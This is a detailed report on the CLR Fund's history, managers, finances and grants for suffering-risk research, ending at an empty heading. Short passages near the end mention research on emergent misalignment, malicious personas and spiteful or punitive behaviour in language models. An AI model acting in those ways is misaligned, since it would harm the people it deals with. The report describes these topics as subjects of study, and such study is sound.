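# The CLR Fund (formerly the EAF Fund): its managers, its grants and its priorities

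## What the fund is and who has decided its grants

The CLR Fund is a small fund that makes grants for research on preventing suffering on a vast scale, especially suffering that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity in London, runs the fund and pools donations for it, and a few fund managers vote on who receives the money. Most recipients are individual researchers and students. The public record of grants, on CLR's *CLR Fund* page, has 46 entries from September 2018 to March 2026, worth roughly $1.6 million in all.

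CLR has loose ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible. Within that movement it belongs to the longtermists, who give priority to effects on the long-term future. CLR's main concern is the risk of a future with enormous amounts of suffering, which it calls an "s-risk", whereas most longtermist funders worry first about human extinction.

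### What counts as an s-risk

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, such as many future sentient beings locked into misery. The term originally referred to the amount of suffering, whatever else the future held. The fund's first mission statement nevertheless treated "s-risks" and "worst-case risks" as the same thing. In the discussion under the announcement, the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund*, a reader quoted an explanation of the term that counted as an s-risk any event leading to a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones. That future would have ten billion happy lives for every unhappy one, and the reader thought it a pretty amazing outcome, not something to prevent.

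The reader also asked whether the fund regarded human extinction as the more benign of the two outcomes. One manager answered that he personally did, but that his colleague Jonas Vollmer took the opposite view. He said the difference would not affect grants, because the managers wanted to avoid anything that was mildly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. The foundation then reworded the mission as reducing "the worst s-risks" from advanced AI.

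CLR later changed the definition, and a member of CLR posted the new wording in the same discussion. It defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the expected future suffering that people can still influence.

A commenter pointed out that this definition can be read in two ways. Suppose an event has probability *p*, and that future suffering will be *S₁* if it happens and *S₀* if it does not. Expected suffering is then *X* = *pS₁* + (1 − *p*)*S₀*. On one reading, the event is an s-risk if *S₁* is far above *X*. But *S₁* − *X* equals (1 − *p*)(*S₁* − *S₀*), which shrinks towards zero as the event becomes certain, so a nearly inevitable catastrophe would not count. The other reading compares *S₁* − *S₀* with *X*, so such a catastrophe would count. On either reading, an event can stop being an s-risk merely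 because people come to expect more suffering from some unrelated source, which the commenter found potentially unintuitive. A relative definition is useful to a grantmaker, though, because it directs attention to the few scenarios from which most of the expected suffering comes.

### From REG Fund to CLR Fund

The fund began inside the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity. It was first called the REG Fund, after Raising for Effective Giving, EAF's fundraising project among poker players. EAF launched it under the new name "EAF Fund" in November 2018, while still using the old name for a donation-matching campaign. Readers complained that the new name was uninformative to outsiders. The managers had seriously considered "S-risk Fund", but EAF staff explained that this name would make it harder to raise money from people new to the ideas, including poker professionals.

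The EAF Fund became the CLR Fund as part of a reorganisation at EAF. EAF's research arm, the Foundational Research Institute, dated from July 2013. The institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020, according to EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry, and EAF put all its work on s-risks under that name.

At that point CLR was still a project of EAF, not a separate legal entity. It became a charity in England and Wales on 7 July 2021 (Charity Commission, *Center on Long-Term Risk*) and moved its operations there at the end of that year. The fund is a restricted fund in the charity's accounts, meaning that CLR may spend the money only on the purpose for which donors gave it. It has no separate legal existence. EAF began liquidation in 2024 and, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page (2026), ceased operations in 2025.

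### The fund managers

Seven people have served as managers. The table uses the manager names CLR lists for each grant and dates each grant by its first payment. It leaves out later instalments, some of which CLR lists under the first three managers as late as September 2021.

| First payments | Fund managers | New grants |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2018 to 20 August 2020 | Brian Tomasik, Jonas Vollmer, Lukas Gloor | 13 |
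| 28 May to 22 July 2021 | Brian Tomasik, Jonas Vollmer | 2 |
| 22 July to 23 December 2021 | Brian Tomasik, Emery Cooper, Stefan Torges | 4 |
| 25 August 2021 to 17 November 2022 | Linh Chi Nguyen, Tobias Baumann, Emery Cooper, Stefan Torges | 9 |
| 10 January 2023 to 30 March 2026 | Tobias Baumann, Emery Cooper, Stefan Torges | 18 |

EAF chose the first three managers for their familiarity with its mission, their research expertise and the time they could give, and its board approved them. Gloor led prioritisation at EAF. He had helped establish the term "s-risk" and worked on which approaches to AI safety would do the least harm if they failed. Tomasik, who studied computer science, mathematics, statistics and economics, had written at length on ethics and animal welfare from a view that puts suffering first, and had helped found the Foundational Research Institute. Vollmer was EAF's co-executive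 director and had degrees in medicine and economics. He also advised the Long-Term Future Fund, a larger longtermist fund to which the EAF Fund was an alternative, and hoped to coordinate the two.

During 2021, Cooper replaced Gloor, Torges replaced Vollmer and Baumann replaced Tomasik, and Nguyen joined as a fourth manager. The groups of managers in the table overlap in time, however. Tomasik appears with Cooper and Torges on grants that CLR paid in October and December 2021, but the group with Baumann and Nguyen already appears on a grant from August. Vollmer appears on grants as late as July 2021, a year after he left CLR's staff.

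Cooper studied mathematics and statistics at Cambridge, worked on game theory and machine learning at CLR, and was one of its lead researchers until August 2023. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) describes Torges as head of operations and community-building. He left the staff in June 2023 and became a trustee the next month. He has since handled much larger sums. Forethought's *Stefan Torges* profile credits him with overseeing more than $20 million in AI safety grants at Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that also funds CLR. Baumann is a former quantitative trader who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, another group concerned with s-risks, and began a PhD on how machine-learning systems can learn to cooperate. He has been a trustee of CLR since December 2021. Nguyen has been a trustee since January 2022 and stayed on the board after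 her name stopped appearing on the grants.

All seven had worked for EAF or CLR, advised it or sat on its board. That suits a field which, according to EAF at the launch, had no senior academics who could judge a proposal by its expected effect on s-risks. It also means the people choosing the grants came from the same small circle as many applicants.

It is not quite certain who manages the fund today. CLR gives the number of managers as three and lists Baumann, Cooper and Torges for its latest grant, from March 2026. But the commercial listing Granted AI's *Center on Long-Term Risk CLR Fund for AI Suffering Risks* has Tristan Cook in place of Torges. A longer entry, Granted AI's *Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) Fund*, includes a biography of Cook in what looks like CLR's own text. That text must predate October 2025, because it reports no grants yet that year, and CLR lists Torges for all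 three grants made since. CLR's *Team* page lists Cook as managing director and Torges as a trustee, but doesn't identify the fund's managers. CLR's accounts describe two of the managers as board members. Cook is not a trustee, so if he has replaced Torges, Baumann is the only board member left among the managers.

### How the managers decide and who pays

A simple majority of the managers decides each grant. That means two votes when there are three managers, and three votes when there were four, in 2021 and 2022. CLR's board appoints the managers, and two of them are board members, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024). In 2022 those two were Baumann and Nguyen. In the first half of 2023 only Baumann was both a board member and a listed manager, and from July 2023 the two were Baumann and Torges.

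Individuals, charities and academic institutions can apply for grants. The managers may not fund CLR or its affiliated projects, because that would be a conflict of interest. They may fund CLR's former staff and people about to join it as research fellows, and both groups have received grants. Universities may add at most 10% to a project's direct costs for overheads. Applications are now open all year, and the managers consider them as they arrive.

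EAF paid every grant until CLR became independent, and for some time afterwards it continued to make grants that CLR's managers recommended. The UK charity paid no grants before the end of 2022. Its first payment on the list dates from May 2023, and EAF's last from May 2024. Of the 46 grants, EAF paid 32 and the UK charity 14. Three recipients are anonymous to the public, but the charity that paid them knows who they are.

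### Money in and money out

The fund held $68,638 on 27 November 2018, and Effective Altruism Foundation staff expected to allocate between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year. The fund paid out about $245,000 from its launch to the end of 2019.

Nearly all of that came from a single open application round in 2019, which produced six grants totalling $221,306. They ranged from $5,000 for a student's travel to $81,503 for a philosopher's research leave. Meanwhile, donations far exceeded grants. In December 2019, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) reported that the fund held another $600,000 that the organisation had not managed to spend. For the balance to grow that much, roughly $750,000 must have come in within about a year, including any investment gains.

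This was partly because EAF never hired the research analyst it had planned to have support the managers and perhaps take over some of the grantmaking. That left three people with other responsibilities to find and assess applicants in a field with very few researchers. CLR advised anyone thinking of giving to the fund to give to CLR itself instead, because the fund could use little more money.

A year later, on 30 November 2020, the balance had hardly changed, at $576,879. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) concluded in its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* that general application rounds had not been very valuable so far. It proposed to investigate particular fields and then approach promising people in them. During 2020 staff had looked briefly at three fields: concern for a wider circle of beings, the danger from malevolent people, and machine learning applied to bargaining. For the last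 two, they found that CLR needed to do more research itself before it could tell what was worth funding.

Grants then increased for one year. The next table shows the entries on CLR's list by year. Pounds and euros are converted at roughly the exchange rates of the time, and instalments are counted in the year they were paid.

| Year | New grants | Paid out (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | $53,000 |
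| 2019 | 6 | $217,000 |
| 2020 | 5 | $286,000 |
| 2021 | 7 | $550,000 |
| 2022 | 8 | $250,000 |
| 2023 | 5 | $98,000 |
| 2024 | 10 | $170,000 |
| 2025 | 1 | $1,300 |
| 2026, to March | 2 | $6,600 |

The 46 entries add up to $1,391,501, £190,655 and €2,500, with each currency counted separately. Payments peaked in 2021, when one grant of $251,060 to the University of Michigan made up nearly half of the year's total. The fund made the most new grants in 2024 but paid out less than a third as much as in 2021. It has made only three grants since the start of 2025, worth about $8,000 together.

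Lack of money does not seem to be the reason. The restricted fund stood at £118,787 at the end of 2022, £128,044 at the end of 2023 and £127,507 at the end of 2024. The 2024 balance is about twenty times what the fund has paid out since. The true reserves may have been larger, because these figures come from the UK charity's accounts, which may not include donations that EAF was holding for the fund. When EAF went into liquidation, it passed both restricted and unrestricted donations to CLR. Granted AI puts the current balance at about $387,000, though no CLR document confirms this. Around the same time, CLR's executive director stepped down (in late 2024), a new leadership team formally started (in February 2025), and the charity cut back its community-building work as temporary contracts ended.

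CLR's accounts do not match its grant list, so the yearly figures need some caution. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* for 2023 records seven grants, three from CLR worth £31,533 and four from EAF worth £63,900. The list has five for that year, two from CLR and three from EAF. The three EAF entries total almost exactly £63,900 at the exchange rates of the time, so only the number of EAF grants differs. The two CLR entries total about £15,500, which leaves about £16,000 unlisted, and the notes to the accounts give only totals. For 2024 the accounts record three grants from CLR and the list has nine, but the totals are close, at £128,874 in the accounts and roughly £131,000 in the list.

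The list and the accounts differ most for July 2021 to December 2022, the period covered by the first set of accounts. In those accounts, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reports that EAF made nine grants on its advice, worth $304,350. The list has fourteen new grants for the same period, worth more than twice as much in total. CLR has not published a reconciliation. The list is the fuller record for that period, but it evidently leaves something out in 2023, so the total of $1.6 million is a close but unaudited estimate.

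## Grants for research on conflict and cooperation between AI systems

The fund has spent more than $550,000, about a third of its total, on research into how advanced AI systems might fight, bargain or cooperate. This follows from the views of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which wrote in its plans for 2020 that s-risks could arise from malevolence, accident or conflict, and judged those from conflict to be among the most important, tractable and neglected. It thought threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people using them, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

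### Threats, commitments and failed bargaining

A threatener has the most leverage when threatening to do what the target most wants to prevent. If an AI system has learned to protect people, the obvious way to extort it is to threaten people, an example Baumann gives in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. By the same logic, an AI system that cares about suffering could attract threats to cause suffering.

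A rational threatener would normally have no reason to carry out a threat after the target refuses, because doing so would leave it worse off and could no longer change the target's answer. Clifton argued in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), CLR's research agenda, that this changes if the threatener can bind itself in advance. AI systems might be able to bind themselves by rewriting their own code or by building successors that cannot back down.

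Each side then has a reason to commit first. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants to be seen throwing out the steering wheel. In his version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, but both lose 10 if they crash. In one equilibrium, each driver goes straight a tenth of the time, so they crash in 1% of games even though both are rational.

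Bargaining can also fail because the two sides know different things. Suppose two countries want a territory worth *d*. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each would suffer losses worth *c*. On average, fighting gives the first country *pd* − *c* and the second (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. If they let a trusted simulator pick the winner at random with the same odds, both avoid the losses of war. But they must first agree on *p*, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. They must also trust each other to accept the result.

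The fund's first call for applications was largely a list of questions about conflict and cooperation between AI systems. The fund had about $800,000 available and asked for work on surrogate goals, program games, people's behaviour towards AI systems in high-stakes disputes, and how new technology might make commitments more credible (EAF Fund, 2019). It also sought research on acausal interaction and the foundations of rational agency. The managers welcomed policy research too, but mostly advised against focusing it on s-risks because the field was too young.

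Clifton acknowledged that this research could do harm, because a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective. He also cited the argument that crude models of rationality had done damage in Cold War strategy.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a harmless goal given to an AI system so that threats target it instead of what matters. In an example with invented numbers, an AI agent manages resources for an owner who cares about some bystanders, and someone threatens to harm the bystanders unless the agent hands over the resources. One time in ten, the agent refuses and the threat is carried out, causing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units.

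Now the owner gives the agent a second goal, to stop the threatener from burning some of its own money, and the agent defends this goal as hard as it defends the bystanders. The threatener then targets the money instead of the bystanders. The agent gives in as often as before, and the threatener burns the money one time in ten. The expected harm to the bystanders is zero. The owner still loses resources whenever the agent gives in, because a surrogate goal doesn't prevent this.

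For this to work, the threatener must believe that the agent cares about the money. If only 60% of threateners believed it, the rest would still threaten the bystanders, and the expected harm would be 40. Baumann points out that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to keep it secret, so it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it.

The agent must also respond to both threats in the same way, and the threatener must lose about the same amount by carrying out either one. In Clifton's example, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out the original threat and 1.9 by carrying out the surrogate threat, a difference just large enough to make it switch. A much smaller loss from the surrogate threat would make extortion more attractive. This may be hard to get right because neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. Baumann discusses this obstacle under the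 heading of private information in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*.

Finally, the surrogate goal must not distract the agent when nobody is threatening it. Baumann therefore uses an odd example, an agent that cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Clifton adds that an agent with one surrogate goal may want a second to protect the first. If each must be slightly easier to threaten than the last, the agent could end up giving away far more than before.

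In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models, using threats to burn money as the surrogate. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked badly. Two other methods worked much better, and about equally well. One was to train the model further on matched pairs of threats. The other used three separate prompts, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary one, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.

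The separation matters because a model might be less likely to give in if it has information that the threat is harmless. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. These experiments cover only the target, so how to convince a threatener remains an open question.

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Such an improvement changes how agents bargain and leaves every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would have gone. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives an example that involves no change of goals. Two countries dispute a sea passage, and each can assert its claim with its navy or with an announcement. Each hopes to win outright, for a payoff near 5, but no single agreement can give both that much because their payoffs never add up to more than 7.

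The countries can still agree to play the game on paper first. Each secretly writes down "navy" or "announcement", and they then settle the real dispute by a lottery whose odds depend on what both wrote. They choose the odds in advance so that every payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.6*v* + 2.

| What the countries choose | Payoffs in the original game | Average payoffs after the paper game |
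|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One chooses navy, the other announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

(Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last outcome, but their own formula gives −4, which an even lottery between the first and last original outcomes would produce.) Since no payoff in the original game is above 5, 0.6*v* + 2 is never lower than *v*. Nobody needs to predict who would have won. The argument assumes that, because the two games have the same structure, the countries make the same choices on paper as they would have made at sea. It would fail if a country became more aggressive because a clash now does less harm.

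### Program games and Nisan Stiennon

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Clifton uses the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 3 and the other loses nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect.

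Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player loses 1. A player who submits a program with different code makes the other program defect and loses at least 2, so neither player has a reason to switch.

The trick is fragile, since one extra space in the code would make two equally cooperative programs defect. In *49* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP about program games, the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament where many entrants just checked whether the other program contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". He doubted that this quite made sense, although crude checks can be better than nothing. Another difficulty, Clifton notes, is that a robot may submit cooperative code and then press the button to defect.

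In May 2021 the fund gave Nisan Stiennon $81,000 to spend a year working on a definition of "trying to cooperate" instead of working in industry. Such a definition is needed to design an agent that recognises any other agent that is trying to cooperate, however its code is written. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, he planned to prove theorems about programs that read each other's code, using reflective oracles (idealised devices that let programs reason about one another without an endless regress) and domain theory, a branch of mathematics that can describe self-referring programs.

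The managers considered the question central to CLR's agenda. Based on Stiennon's CV, one reference and his conversation with a staff member, they thought he had a good enough chance of making progress. They were unsure whether his exact methods were ideal.

Six months later Stiennon published *My take on higher-order game theory* (2021), a blog post that acknowledges CLR's grant. It sorts agents by how deeply they think about each other. An order-zero agent picks the action with the best worst case, an order-one agent responds to a prediction of its opponent's action, and an order-two agent chooses knowing that its opponent will respond to its choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an order-three agent can do better still by setting its probability of cooperating to 51% of its opponent's, so that the opponent does best by always cooperating.

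The post is the only publication traceable to the $81,000. Stiennon called it a work in progress with no big new ideas, and he left much of the mathematics open. He promised a sequel about an agent that reaches an efficient outcome when it plays against itself. His LessWrong profile, under the name Nisan, shows three later posts up to October 2024, none of them about game theory.

### Michael Wellman and simulated bargaining

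The fund's largest grant, $251,060 in October 2021, went to the University of Michigan for work by the computer scientist Michael Wellman. He planned to extend a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis and use it to design and evaluate AI agents that bargain. The grant covered two years of costs, including some of Wellman's and a senior scientist's time, a graduate student, travel and computing.

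Ordinary game theory starts from a table of payoffs, which nobody can write down for a complicated negotiation or market. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes how to estimate one by simulation. Researchers build a simulator, choose a few strategies and run them against each other many times. They fill in the table with the average results and look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Then they search for a new strategy that would do better against that equilibrium, add it to the table and repeat. A study of this kind helped to explain ruinous price cutting in a 2003 tournament of trading programs. But the result depends on how accurate the simulator is, and it covers only the strategies that somebody has tried.

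CLR made the grant because publications might draw machine-learning researchers' attention to bargaining, and because others might use Wellman's training environments and algorithms to work on it. CLR also cited his record of interest in AI safety. The managers disagreed about "the ultimate merit of this line of research", but concluded that it was worth the risk. CLR has not said how each manager voted.

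Wellman's group went on to publish relevant work, but CLR names no publication that came out of the grant, so the connection is inferred from timing and subject. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2023), which appeared during the grant period, improved the step that finds new strategies. A strategy trained against an exact equilibrium can become too specialised, so Wang and Wellman stopped the search for the equilibrium early, once no player could gain more than a set amount by switching strategies. This found good strategies faster in a simplified form of poker and in games such as Hex and Go. The method is a general technical advance with no special connection to threats.

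Later work comes closer to what the managers wanted. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, uses the method to study how language models divide items they value differently. Wellman is one of its four authors. He also co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), whose 44 authors include Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, whose doctoral studies the fund supported. So Wellman stayed in the field, though he might have done so without the grant.

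### Samuel Martin and the link to catastrophe

In July 2021, three months before the grant to Wellman, the fund began paying Samuel Martin to find out how research like this connects to actual catastrophes. He received £12,000 for three months and then £24,000 for each of two six-month extensions, a total of £60,000 ($78,165). The fund gave him another £26,000 in January 2023, bringing his total to £86,000.

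Several research agendas in CLR's own field aimed to make systems of many AI agents safe, but it remained unclear which failures they would prevent or what a safe agent would look like. CLR funded Martin's project because of this uncertainty. He had worked on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The managers expected the project to clarify the uses of cooperative AI, research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. They recorded no particular doubts about Martin or his plan.

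By 2022 he was asking more specifically whether work to reduce AI conflict is redundant with work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend. If alignment succeeded, AI systems might avoid disastrous conflicts without work aimed specifically at preventing them. That year Martin, Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni published a series of posts, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) lists the series among the year's selected research but says it "didn't get much engagement".

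This is the clearest case of a grantee's question becoming part of CLR's own published research. The final £26,000 was specifically for linking multi-agent research to s-risk scenarios. CLR has not published its reasons for grants first made after 2021, and it names no result for this one.

### Acausal interaction, Daniel Kokotajlo and Arif Ahmed

Some of the fund's most speculative grants concern acausal interaction, meaning influence between agents that have no causal contact but resemble or reason about one another. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies a universe so large that it contains many similar agents who can never meet. If one of them chooses to promote the others' values, that is evidence that the others will do the same, and all of them could gain.

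Whether such evidence should count depends on one's decision theory. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects matter, while under evidential decision theory, what the action indicates about the rest of the world matters too. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the other player will make the same choice as you with probability *q*. Under evidential decision theory, cooperating has an expected payoff of −*q* − 3(1 − *q*) and defecting has −2*q*, so cooperating is better whenever *q* is above 3/4. Under causal decision theory, you should defect at every value of *q*, because your choice does not affect the other player's. For two copies of the same AI model, *q* might be close to 1.

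In November 2018 the fund gave the philosophy student Daniel Kokotajlo $27,450 so that he could stop teaching for a year and double his research hours. The managers wanted to know whether acausal interactions between AI systems are possible and what they would mean for people trying to do good. In its review of 2019, CLR listed two posts that Kokotajlo wrote as a grantee of the fund. One, on "commitment races", examined the pressure to make commitments too early. Clifton used the idea in CLR's agenda. The other was about whether a slow transition to powerful AI could still leave one group in charge. Kokotajlo later joined CLR and built a model of cooperation in large worlds, but much of that work was still unpublished when he left for OpenAI in early 2022.

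In October 2019, the fund granted Arif Ahmed £66,000 ($81,503) for work in academic philosophy. The money bought out his teaching at Cambridge for a year. Ahmed had already written a book on evidential decision theory and planned another. The managers hoped for results that could eventually help competing AI systems reach more cooperative outcomes, and they wanted philosophers to take the weaknesses of causal reasoning more seriously. They also wanted practice in making grants to academics. They questioned whether work this abstract would ever apply to AI safety. CLR has not reported what came of the grant.

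### The small grants since 2023

The fund still supports these subjects, but with much less money. The five grants below total about $32,000, roughly an eighth of what Wellman's project received. The right-hand column shows the closest work in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

| Recipient and date | Amount | Subject | Related work at CLR in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
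| Nathaniel Sauerberg, September 2023 | $15,277 | Safe Pareto improvements through cryptographic commitment (teaching buy-out) | Drafting proposals for AI companies to encourage safe Pareto improvements |
| Timothy Chan, July 2024 | £9,000 | Joint project testing models for punitive behaviour | Unpublished research on training that might make models spiteful |
| Sung En Chiang, September 2024 | £2,000 | The "cheating problem" in safe Pareto improvements | Studying when AI systems would fail to use them |
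| Anders Cairns Woodruff, October 2025 | $1,300 | Causes of emergent misalignment, and ways to reduce it | Research on malicious "personas" in language models |
| Tim Parker, March 2026 | £1,200 | Acausal interactions between advanced AI agents | Advice on avoiding serious mistakes in acausal trade |

Sauerberg's 2025 paper with Oesterheld closely matches the subject of his grant. The countries in their example could use cryptographic coin flips to prove that they had run the agreed lottery honestly. CLR does not say whether the paper came from the grant, and it names no results for the other four grants. It also does not explain the "cheating problem", which presumably concerns agents that bargain differently once they know a safe Pareto improvement is in place.

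Chan's and Woodruff's subjects are further from the game theory of 2019. A model disposed to punish might cause harm even when it gains nothing. Emergent misalignment is the finding that narrow training on bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general. CLR worked on the original paper and considers malicious personas an especially worrying failure from an s-risk perspective. It also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique for steering what a model generalises from its training.

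By 2025, CLR divided its main research between experiments on language models and safe Pareto improvements, and it also worked on acausal safety. Its review does not list program games or empirical game-theoretic analysis as priorities, though the fund has granted over $330,000 for work on them. CLR also sees a risk that some attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. For 2026, it hoped to raise $400,000 for its own work, including the salaries of one to three more empirical researchers. The fund's latest grant on acausal interactions was £1,200 to Parker.

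## Grants for study, careers and concern for animals

The fund has mostly supported individuals. Of its 46 grants, 41 went to one person each, one to a team of four, and four to institutions. Many of these grants were not for a particular piece of research. Twelve, totalling $606,413 and £67,535, supported people studying for a degree and made up roughly two fifths of all the money granted. The table uses the types in CLR's grant list and converts pounds and euros at the exchange rates of the time.

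| Type of grant | Grants | Amount (approximate) | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 25 | $775,000 | 47% |
| Study | 12 | $692,000 | 42% |
| Teaching buy-out | 4 | $134,000 | 8% |
| Career support | 5 | $30,000 | 2% |

Research would have received less than study without the grant for Michael Wellman's project at the University of Michigan. By 2024 most of the fund's money went to study. Five of that year's ten new grants were for study, and they made up about $147,000 of the $170,000 it paid out.

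This was partly planned from the start. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *First application round of the EAF Fund* (2019) invited applications for scholarships and self-study as a way to build capacity. It prioritized people's talent and the quality of their work over the size of the community. Project grants can do little for research on s-risks if hardly anyone can do the projects.

### Johannes Treutlein's master's degree

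The largest scholarship, and the second-largest grant overall, went to Johannes Treutlein for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto. He received $144,579 in three payments. The first, in June 2020, was C$129,784 ($95,596), of which C$54,474 covered tuition. The rest was for living costs and ways to save time, such as renting a flat near the university. The pandemic delayed his start by several months, so the fund added $24,186 to cover the wait. It added about $24,800 more in March 2022, because the original stipend covered only 17 months and he had decided to study for the full two years.

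The managers described the grant as an investment in his career in technical AI safety research. They cited his academic results, his offers from several competitive master's and PhD programmes, and his work on decision theory, including a paper he wrote with the philosopher William MacAskill and others. He had also given up a successful career in music for a riskier one in mathematics and machine learning, mainly to do good.

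They did not expect him to make s-risks his main focus. He planned to work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, following part of CLR's research agenda, and they hoped he would occasionally contribute to the fund's priorities. That makes sense if an AI safety researcher who understands s-risks is useful wherever he works. But it is a modest expectation for $144,579, and it gives donors little to judge the grant by. His 2023 paper on evidential cooperation in large worlds is the sort of contribution they hoped for, though CLR doesn't link it to the scholarship.

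Treutlein had also worked for CLR, and two of the three managers had been his colleagues. CLR disclosed this in its published reasons for the grant, writing that the managers had carefully considered the conflict of interest and were confident enough in their assessment to go ahead "in this particular case". The third manager also supported the grant, but under the fund's voting rule the two former colleagues could have approved it without him. CLR does not mention any outside review.

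### Other former staff

CLR had used the same words about a conflict of interest eight months earlier for Tobias Pulver, another former staff member with whom two of the managers had worked. The fund gave him 63,000 Swiss francs ($63,456) for a two-year master's degree in Comparative and International Studies at ETH Zurich, and later $1,941 for a survey he did as part of it. He had decided that AI governance suited him better than his work at CLR, and had tested this with a research project of his own, which the managers thought was sound. He closely matched one of the examples in the 2019 call, someone familiar with the foundation's research who wanted a degree relevant to AI governance.

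Kaj Sotala, also former staff, received €45,000 ($50,083) in January 2020 for independent research on multi-agent models of mind, which treat a person's mind as a collection of parts that may want different things. The managers thought highly of him, partly because he had co-written an influential early paper on s-risks. They considered his current work "only indirectly relevant to s-risks and longtermism", and said they were supporting his research in general. They preferred a grant to a job because his research was distinct from CLR's priorities. This is odd, since the fund and CLR had much the same priorities. Sotala continued the work, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* lists new posts in his series among grantees' publications that year, along with two articles by Arif Ahmed in the philosophy journal *Mind*. It does not say whether the fund's money paid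 for any of them.

Caspar Oesterheld received more than either, $100,000 in two equal parts from August 2021. He was a fourth-year PhD student in computer science at Duke University and was likely to move to a new lab at Carnegie Mellon University focused on his research interests. The money was meant to give him more time for research and let him visit collaborators more often. The managers cited his solid publication record and his commitment to CLR's mission.

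The published reasons for the grants to Pulver and Treutlein mention a conflict of interest, but those for Oesterheld's grant do not. Yet he had been a researcher at CLR from 2016 to 2018, according to the center, and by the end of 2022 he was writing a paper with Emery Cooper, one of the four managers listed for the grant. His record may well have justified the money anyway, and the managers may have dealt with the conflict privately.

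### Students and career changers

Anthony DiGiovanni was a second-year PhD student in statistics at the University of Michigan when the fund began supporting him in August 2020. He received $83,343 over three semesters. The first payment of $36,081 covered his tuition and a stipend of $2,700 a month for four months, so he did not have to work as a teaching assistant on an introductory course. He estimated that this would free about 15 hours a week for 15 weeks, or 225 hours at a cost of $160 each. The hourly cost was high because tuition made up about 70% of the payment. The managers thought teaching would be much worse for his career, and his supervisor agreed.

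Rory Svarc's grant cost much less per hour saved. He received $28,528 for the second year of an economics master's at Birkbeck College in London, because he could not get a student loan for a second graduate degree and would otherwise have needed a full-time job. He expected the grant to save him 45 hours a week, which would work out at about $24 an hour even over only six months. The managers thought he might well save fewer hours, but still considered the grant worthwhile.

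In July 2021 the fund gave Timothy Chan £4,500 ($6,393) to move from Hong Kong to Beijing for four months and work alongside other people interested in global priorities. The managers thought he was seriously committed to reducing s-risks and might contribute to the field later. In 2022 the fund gave him $85,144, its fourth-largest grant, for a master's degree in computer science for graduates of other subjects. By 2024 he was working in the field, as part of the project on punitive behaviour in AI models.

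The other career-support grants were between $4,900 and $7,200. Riley Harris, a master's student in Adelaide, received $5,000 for summer schools and conferences, to help him find out whether an economics PhD would suit him. One manager doubted that he could quickly get up to speed on s-risks and do outstanding original work. Winston Oswald-Drummond received $7,000 to work with a college consultant for six months on his applications to transfer to a top university. An anonymous recipient got $7,200 to think about their next career step, and Miranda Zhang got $4,900 for a similar purpose. For Oswald-Drummond and the anonymous recipient, the managers' main evidence was a strong commitment to CLR's mission. They justified both grants in almost the same way, saying that the recipient "might make important contributions in the future".

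### A proposal the reviewers doubted

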